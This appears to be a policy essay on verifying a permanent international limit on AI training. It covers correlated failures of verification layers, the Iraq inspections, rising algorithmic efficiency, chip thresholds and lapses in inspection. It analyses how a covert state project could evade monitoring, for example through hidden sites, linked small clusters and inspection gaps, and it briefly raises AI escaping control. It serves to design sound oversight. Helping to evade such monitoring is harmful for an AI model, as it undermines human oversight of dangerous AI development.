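Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might accept 90 percent confidence in its conclusion. That could be enough for a treaty between two states that can each tolerate some cheating, but a ceiling requires that nobody exceed it. If the verifier is 90 percent confident that each of ten parties is complying, and the parties' decisions are independent, the chance that all ten are complying is 35 percent.

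### When methods fail together

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence of a violation. Suppose each of four signs is three times as likely if there is a violation as if there isn't. With a prior of 5 percent, one sign raises the probability of a violation to 14 percent, and all four raise it to 81 percent. This assumes the signs are independent. If a secret but lawful military computing center would explain all four, they are only slightly stronger evidence together than one would be alone.

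The chance of missing a violation also depends on whether the methods fail independently. If three methods each miss 30 percent of violations and their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If a single trick defeats all three, they can jointly miss as much as 30 percent. Even if only one violating project in ten has such a trick, and each method's overall miss rate is still 30 percent, the joint rate is about 11 percent, about four times the independent figure.

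Engineers who rely on several layers of protection have the same problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. Experiments give reason to doubt such figures. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written separately by different people to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failures. It adds that AI models' errors tend to become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make AI inspectors more likely to miss the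 same violations.

This bears on the main claim of Baker and colleagues, that states could build six "largely independent" layers of verification. The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently missed 30 percent of violations, fewer than one violation in 1,000 would escape all six. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, but the two groups failed independently of each other, 9 percent would escape.

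The layers share some weaknesses. A small, loyal and closely watched staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence. Taps and sensors record nothing in a building the verifier doesn't know about. Chips that block forbidden work could help there, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone must first find the chip factories and older clusters, probably with satellites and other less technical methods. They therefore call this protection only partly redundant. A project with few staff, a hidden site and chips from before the agreement might escape most of the six layers.

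Some connections between layers help the verifier. For example, the specialists a state needs to defeat a chip's security features might reveal what it is doing. An expert in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design. The claim that the layers are independent is therefore more convincing for cheating inside declared data centers than for cheating inside hidden ones.

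Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater who wants to avoid getting caught will pick the part of the system with the lowest chance of detection. If the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a false training record but a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, its chance of catching a careful cheater is about 40 percent, and further checks on training records would not improve that.

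### False alarms over fifty years

A permanent agreement gives even a good method plenty of time to go wrong. If a compliant state has a 5 percent chance of setting off a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

With ten compliant parties, the verifier should expect about 25 false alarms in that time, or one every two years. After clearing two dozen of them, its staff may assume the next one is false too and miss a real violation.

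The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. To cut one state's risk of a false alarm over fifty years from 92 to 10 percent, it would have to lower the yearly false-alarm rate from 5 to about 0.2 percent. If the measurements follow a bell curve, this stricter standard would also reduce the share of violations it catches from 90 to about 53 percent. Adding a second, independent check with the original error rates works much better. If the verifier raises an alarm only when both checks indicate a violation, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25 percent a year, and it still catches 81 percent of violations.

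A long run of clean results can also mislead. Applying Bayes' rule to ten clean years as if they were independent would lower the 5 percent prior to about one in 100 billion. No verifier should believe that number, because repeated searches by the same method aren't independent.

### Iraq, 2002–2003

The case against Iraq before the American-led invasion is the best-known false positive in the history of arms inspection. Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before 1991, so many governments thought it likely from the start that it was hiding weapons again. The United States and Britain gave the threat from these supposed weapons as their main reason for the war (RFE/RL, *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded*, 2004).

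Inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002. By the end of February, the UN team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to a summary of its report published by Scoop. All the inspections were unannounced, and Iraq gave prompt access in nearly every case.

The IAEA's *Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, which its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, presented to the Security Council on March 7, 2003, covered another 218 inspections at 141 sites. He reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Two prominent pieces of evidence had also failed:

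- **Aluminum tubes.** American officials had said that Iraq wanted them for uranium centrifuges. The IAEA examined designs, purchase records and committee minutes, and found no evidence of any use except in rockets.
- **Uranium from Niger.** Several states had supplied documents about a supposed sale. The IAEA compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that they were not authentic.

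Sources that are not independent can produce a false alarm. Reports from several governments seemed to corroborate each other, but they relied on the same Niger documents. Similarly, the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying.

The inspectors in Iraq still had some open questions about chemical and biological weapons, and the UN record of the March 7 meeting shows that the team working on those questions wanted months more. UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reports that ElBaradei said in January he could probably give credible assurance "within the next few months". But the inspectors left in mid-March, and the invasion began within days.

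Bayes' rule shows why more time could have mattered. If a government was 80 percent sure that Iraq had weapons, one clean result from the method in the earlier example would reduce that to 30 percent. A second, independent clean result would reduce it to 4 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and a government set on war for other reasons might have ignored the clean results.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team commissioned by the American government, searched the country for about 16 months. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports the group's finding that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear program after the 1991 war. The searchers found only a few old chemical munitions, according to The Independent. Even with the whole country under coalition control, the group's head, Charles Duelfer, could not definitively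 rule out that Iraq had moved some materials abroad, RFE/RL reported.

Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons without inspectors present, so it could not easily prove that they were gone. An owner that scraps AI chips unobserved would have the same problem. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer also found that Saddam Hussein wanted others to think he had more weapons than he did. Iraq was therefore likely to act evasively whether or not it had weapons, so its evasiveness was weak evidence either way.

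### From a question to a finding

A verifier that can only accuse or stay silent will often have to choose between two bad options. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly costly responses to ambiguous evidence. A ceiling agreement could arrange them like this:

| Step | What happens | Cost to an innocent party |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The verifier asks for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts from all sides | Staff time |
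| More data | It checks more chips, workloads and employees connected with the suspicion | Disruption and some loss of privacy |
| A visit | Inspectors enter the site under managed access | Possible exposure of secrets |
| A formal finding | The parties decide whether a violation occurred and how to respond | Sanctions or worse |

At the second step, the verifier could also ask for a more detailed result from a test that normally returns only yes or no, although this would reveal more of the owner's secrets. In an emergency, the verifier could ask the owner to switch off the suspect machines during the investigation. This would stop a violation on declared chips but not on hidden ones.

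Each step needs a deadline, because a covert project can keep training while its owner answers questions. In the earlier example, the other parties had eight months to respond. If questions took two months, gathering extra data took three and a visit took two, only one month would remain for a finding and a shutdown, so the verifier may have to request data and prepare a visit while it waits for the first answer.

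A cheater might also break the rules in many small ways, none of which would justify a finding of violation by itself. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for such cases. The verifier should judge the incidents together, since four ambiguous ones may be much stronger evidence than any one of them.

Besides guilty or innocent, the formal finding could be "unresolved", which could bring extra inspections for a year without accusing anyone. But if the case stayed unresolved indefinitely, suspicious governments would probably treat it as a conviction.

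### How much certainty to demand

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They write that the greater a technology's consequences, the harder it is for governments to set aside the worst scenarios. American nuclear planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. With AI, governments may fear that a superintelligence will escape control or that a rival will cross a critical threshold first. A government that treats every such possibility as likely will never accept a finding of compliance.

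Supporters of a stricter standard can reply that some cheating was tolerable under nuclear treaties. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so a few dozen hidden ones would not have changed the balance much. Daley makes the related point in War on the Rocks that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, but a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. Missing one project could be a mistake that no later inspection could correct.

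A simple rule shows what the two sides disagree about. If *L* is the harm from ignoring a real violation and *C* is the harm from acting against an innocent party, and acting would prevent *L*, a government should act when the probability of a violation is above

C / (C + L).

If acting against a compliant state is as harmful as missing a violation, other states should act when the probability of a violation exceeds 50 percent. If missing a violation is 1,000 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 0.1 percent. In the first example, a state that had just passed its inspection still had a 0.6 percent chance of violating the agreement. Under the 0.1 percent threshold, the others should act against it anyway, and no realistic inspection could satisfy them.

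The irreversibility argument is strong, but it usually assumes that false accusations do little harm. The accusation against Iraq led to a war. A false finding against a major power might end the ceiling and free everyone to race toward superintelligence, which could be just as irreversible. If a false finding had a one in ten chance of ending the ceiling, and that would be as bad as a missed violation, the threshold would rise from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent.

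The threshold should also depend on the action being considered. Questions and routine visits do little harm to an innocent party, so a small suspicion is enough to justify them. Sanctions or an attack on a data center would need much stronger evidence. This approach is compatible with both Panda and McKeon's advice on accusations and the stricter side's demand to investigate even unlikely violations.

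Governments are unlikely to agree on a percentage for each step. Daley proposes that they agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. Treating an unregistered cluster or a refused inspection as a breach in itself would help, because inspectors can establish those facts with near certainty.

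## Keeping detection possible for decades

An agreement can treat an unregistered cluster as a breach only if it specifies how large a cluster must be to require registration. Under a permanent ceiling, that size keeps shrinking as rising algorithmic efficiency lets developers reach the same capability with less computing.

Suppose that exceeding the ceiling takes a training run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the run in the earlier example, and that a hidden site has 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, the site performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, which is too little by a factor of eight. If efficiency triples every year, the site can complete the run within a year after

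log 8 / log 3 ≈ 1.9 years.

The table shows how long it takes for sites of three sizes to reach that point.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 11 years | 24 years | 47 years |
| 3 times | 1.9 years | 4.0 years | 7.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |

Satellites can probably find an undisguised site of 10,000 H100s, but a site of 1,000 looks like a hospital from above, and 16 H100s fit in two servers. If efficiency triples every year, satellites would stop being much use after about four years.

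None of these periods is safe for the verifier, because a cheater doesn't have to wait until the run takes only a year. Even with no efficiency gains, the site with 10,000 H100s could start immediately and finish in eight years. If efficiency triples every year, the cheater would finish soonest by waiting about two years for better methods and then training for 11 months. The chips can stay switched off during the wait, so inspectors would have no heat or electricity use to detect.

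### How fast efficiency is rising

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. This matches a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A sixfold yearly gain is slightly above that range but may still be realistic today, because the study covers the basic training of language models and not newer techniques such as training them to reason at length.

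Testing innovations one at a time gives much lower estimates. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested them on small models and found that they explained less than a tenfold gain over the same 11 years, or about 1.2 times a year. Most of the remaining gain seemed to come from methods that help more as developers use more computing, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Efficiency may therefore have risen quickly for the largest models and slowly for small ones. This would help the verifier, because a small covert project would benefit less from new methods than a frontier company does.

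The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how much methods can matter. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which used more powerful chips. This elevenfold difference compares two companies' models and doesn't measure how fast methods improve each year. Epoch AI also says that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale.

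All these estimates come from years when developers were also buying far more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a result of spending on computing. In their model, AI's time horizon grows in proportion to computing, so an agreement that froze computing would eventually stop most algorithmic progress too. They say their experimental evidence for this is limited.

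Their model also assumes that AI won't take over AI research and keep improving without more chips, which is the case that would worry a verifier most. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to do this could produce dramatically better ones within months, using a fixed amount of computing power. A shortage of chips for experiments and the time needed for each training run would slow the process, but Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both. If Forethought is right, a ceiling would have to be set below the point where AI can do this research, and a project that exceeded it might improve its methods much faster than past rates suggest.

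### Limits on research

Chip limits alone can't stop efficiency from rising, so the parties would also have to restrict research. As noted earlier, Barnett (2025) found that about half of the innovations in two leading models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. In total computation, the figure is around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in less than four days. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", but notes that he did not analyze detection methods in detail.

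Many new methods work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to learn which ones work at scale. A covert group could find promising methods using a few chips, but it would then have to either test them at a scale that inspectors might notice or risk its main training run on an untested method. This protection weakens over time because the tests need fewer chips as the main run shrinks.

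Scher considers three kinds of violator. For established companies, he suggests resident auditors, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could also submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that they are doing no banned research. Academics who defy the ban may publish their results out of conviction, so inspectors could read the scientific literature, as the IAEA already does. A secret state project would neither admit auditors nor publish its results, and finding it would depend mostly on insiders and intelligence.

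To reduce yearly efficiency gains from threefold to 1.2 times, the restrictions would have to slow progress by about five sixths, so that efficiency doubles in almost four years instead of under eight months. If effort on frontier research fell to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, as Scher informally expects under a ban, and progress fell in proportion, this would be more than enough. But progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the remaining researchers would concentrate on the best ideas. AI could also do more of the research, and small models that run on home computers are harder to find than human researchers. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

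Nobody can take back a method once others have learned it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways such knowledge can leak, including conference talks and casual conversation. The strongest protection they describe involves isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They wrote for companies protecting secrets from theft. If laboratories under a ceiling took the same measures, dangerous methods would spread more slowly, but inspectors would find it harder to learn what the laboratories were doing.

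### Sixteen chips in one place

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a limit set low enough to make monitoring hard to avoid. Few households would spend $500,000 on that many chips, but university departments, hospitals and start-ups might. Newer chips would bring more owners under the rule, because a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. An owner could keep six B200s without monitoring, but a standard server with eight would exceed the limit.

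The draft relies on mandatory reporting, supply chain records, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers to locate chips, and police and intelligence agencies would do much of this work. A department with 24 H100s would have to sell eight to get down to the limit of 16, or move the cluster to a monitored site and work on it remotely. Owners below the limit would probably have to keep purchase and resale records, and to open their server rooms if someone reported them. If 1 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were outside large data centers, they could form 12,500 clusters of 16. Visiting each one once a year would take about 30 teams making two visits every working day. Many owners would have fewer than 16, so there would be more places to check.

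Owners could also break the limit together by linking clusters that each comply with it. A hundred clusters of 16, linked over the internet and working at full efficiency, would need only 18 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft forbids training. Scher gives decentralized training methods as an example of research that the parties may want to ban because it threatens verification.

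The larger problem is that the draft's limits would have to fall as efficiency rises. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week. After ten years, a single H100 could pass the limit in half a day, and inspectors would have to worry about individual chips in people's homes. If efficiency grew only 1.2 times a year, then after ten years 16 H100s would still need about ten months to pass the limit. The chip limit can therefore last only if the research restrictions work.

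Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the limit they propose will become more capable, perhaps much more, even before a treaty takes effect. Their draft lets the parties change the limits later. Lowering the limits would be unpopular, because people who had bought a legal cluster would have to give it up.

### Plan A's estimate of a decade

Plan A estimates that a covert project would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, which seems to offer a much larger margin. In its scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Lawful AI researchers have about 200 times as much computing, roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents.

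One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion questioned why a covert project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, since Plan A halts the race about a year short of it and then publishes nearly all research. The reply was that most progress comes from computing power, and the covert project would have very little. The planners also want lawful AI to improve mainly through more chips, because new algorithms, unlike new chips, would spread to the covert project. The estimate therefore depends on algorithms advancing slowly and computing power remaining the bottleneck.

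Other participants thought Plan A overestimated the danger. One argued that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, much faster than the 5 percent yearly loss assumed earlier, so a project that couldn't replace them would not last a decade. They also doubted that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would attempt a covert project. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the planning team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

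The estimate doesn't apply to every ceiling. The decade in Plan A is mostly the time needed for research leading to a decisive advantage, so a ceiling close to the level of existing AI could be broken much sooner. At the usual working speed, 500,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months.

Plan A's supporters don't expect to enforce it forever. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the deal would probably have collapsed after fifty years of inaction. He also expects that dangerous AI will one day need only hardware that a university can afford. Distrustful states could then no longer make such deals, since anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Stopping that trend entirely might require authoritarian-looking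 measures or slower economic growth. He therefore wants to use the time a deal provides within a decade or two.

This is a serious objection to a permanent ceiling, and it comes from people who support a temporary one. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion was more hopeful about long agreements. He or she argued that the great powers might become as friendly in a hundred years as France and Germany have since 1926. Friendlier relations might make enforcement easier, but a cluster of 16 chips would still be just as hard to find.

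### Restricting chips or restricting algorithms

Under Plan A, the number of chips keeps growing while regulators slow the development of new algorithms. The planners prefer this partly because the parties can reverse it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could destroy the other's new computing if the deal failed. It might use remote kill switches or bomb the other's data centers, which would be built in third countries for that purpose (American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada).

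The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because a government that broke the deal could quickly switch them to forbidden research. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that a version of the plan that mainly restricts computing would avoid this problem and be easier to enforce. One participant in the discussion thought heavy restrictions on chip supply might gain 15 to 30 years on their own, even if algorithms continued to improve.

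Regulating algorithms also requires judgments that counting chips does not. A critic in the same discussion imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that makes its chatbot smoother to use. Some academics feel the model has also become smarter, although standard tests don't show it, and complain that the paper is too vague to reconstruct what the company did. By the time American regulators have raised the matter with their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have probably adopted something similar. The critic doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and proposed destroying chip factories and the machines they use. Rebuilding them would take an estimated 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement.

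The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little because lawful projects would have vastly more computing power. If everyone else had given up their chips, the same project could improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold over a decade and be only a few years from automating AI research.

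Restricting chips seems the better foundation for a permanent ceiling. Inspectors can count chips, and because lawful AI isn't supposed to advance under a ceiling, there is less reason to let the stock grow. Having fewer chips may also slow progress in algorithms, if Whitfill and colleagues are right. But the parties would still need to limit research. Scher expects better algorithms and data to keep advancing AI if an agreement controls only computing.

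How openly to publish research is a harder question. Plan A requires laboratories to publish their methods, so that rivals can check them and companies gain less from inventing new ones. One critic instead proposes that Chinese and American officials monitor each other's laboratories and keep new methods from everyone else, but both governments could still use those methods in secret.

### New kinds of chips

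Chip limits also become outdated when the chips change. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which kept most of the H100's speed but had slower links, and sold it legally in China until the rules changed a year later. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s. A ceiling agreement should therefore cover any processor that can be used to exceed the ceiling, rather than rely on a list of chip models or a single technical feature.

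The unit used to count chips, the H100-equivalent, could also become misleading because it compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If developers learned to train well in 4-bit arithmetic, which some newer chips perform about twice as fast as 8-bit, the inventory would understate what those chips can do. Chips based on light or analog circuits might not be measurable in H100-equivalents, in which case inspectors would have to measure how quickly they trained a standard model.

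Scher suggests watching for new chip designs in two places, the design software and the factories. Most advanced chips are designed with software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, and those companies could tell the verifier who is using it and for what. Chipmakers see every design they manufacture, and inspectors could also take finished chips apart. This works while only a few companies can make advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration is ending.

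Monitoring features built into chips would take an estimated five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 400 to 6,600 in that time. The features may also become less secure as they age. One design that Ansari describes checks licenses using ECDSA, a common type of digital signature, with keys fixed in permanent memory. A large quantum computer could forge those signatures, and the only remedy would be to replace the chips.

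### When inspectors lose access

Disputes will probably interrupt inspections at times during a long agreement, and the gaps in inspectors' records may remain after the disputes end. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. At first it let the IAEA's cameras keep recording but withheld the footage. In June 2022 it had 27 of the cameras removed. The agency later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made, and that it could not recover this information. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and inspectors could no longer confirm where its highly enriched uranium was.

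Something similar could happen with chips. Suppose a country's factories make 100,000 H100-equivalents a month and it shuts inspectors out for five months. When they return, up to 500,000 chips may be missing from the records, as many as Plan A's covert project has. Inspectors could estimate production from deliveries of memory and other foreign parts, but a government that had planned the gap might have stockpiled them beforehand. The agreement could require the verifier to assume that factories ran at full capacity during any gap, and to count those chips as missing until the owner showed them to inspectors. The verifier should also keep copies of its records outside the country.

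New START's inspections stopped years before its limits expired. The pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020 and they never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026, after the United States and Russia had used the only extension it allowed. A ceiling with no expiry date wouldn't lapse this way, but its inspections could still be interrupted and a party could still suspend its participation. The parties could agree in advance that a halt to inspections would trigger a response after a fixed number of weeks, so that the limits couldn't go unchecked for years.

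### Updating the rules and keeping the experts

Ordinary treaty amendments are too slow for computing limits that must tighten as algorithms become more efficient. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add such agents to its lists of controlled chemicals. The change, the first to the lists since the treaty began, took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the computing needed for a forbidden model would fall to a twelfth of its original level in that time.

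The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that the law allows updates to this threshold but sets no automatic formula for them. Some experts want to raise it to 10^26 because frontier models keep growing. A ceiling's limits would instead have to fall, and the simplest rule would be to divide them each year by the latest measured gain in efficiency. The new limits could take effect automatically unless a large majority of the parties voted to block them.

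The verifier could measure gains in training efficiency by training the same test model every year on a monitored cluster, with the best methods it knew, and recording how much computing the model needed to reach a fixed score. A covert project might know better methods, so the limits should include a margin. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion argued that Plan A should make efficiency its "primary tripwire", because the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need a lot of computing. The parties to a ceiling could likewise agree in advance what to do if a dangerous cluster became too small for inspectors to find. They might tighten the research restrictions, widen inspections, or accept that they could no longer verify the ceiling.

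Somebody also has to remember how frontier AI works. After 30 years of a ceiling, most people who had trained a frontier model would have retired, and their successors would never have seen one. American weapons engineers had this problem in the 2000s, when they needed to make more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank. The government had kept few records of how it was made in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had left.

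Lost expertise would slow covert projects too, but a government planning to cheat could train its own specialists in secret. The verifier would therefore need a permanent staff who practiced on models just below the ceiling, studied old training records and regularly tried to defeat their own monitoring equipment. These people would know better than almost anyone how to exceed the ceiling without being caught, so the parties would have to monitor them as well, even after they left.
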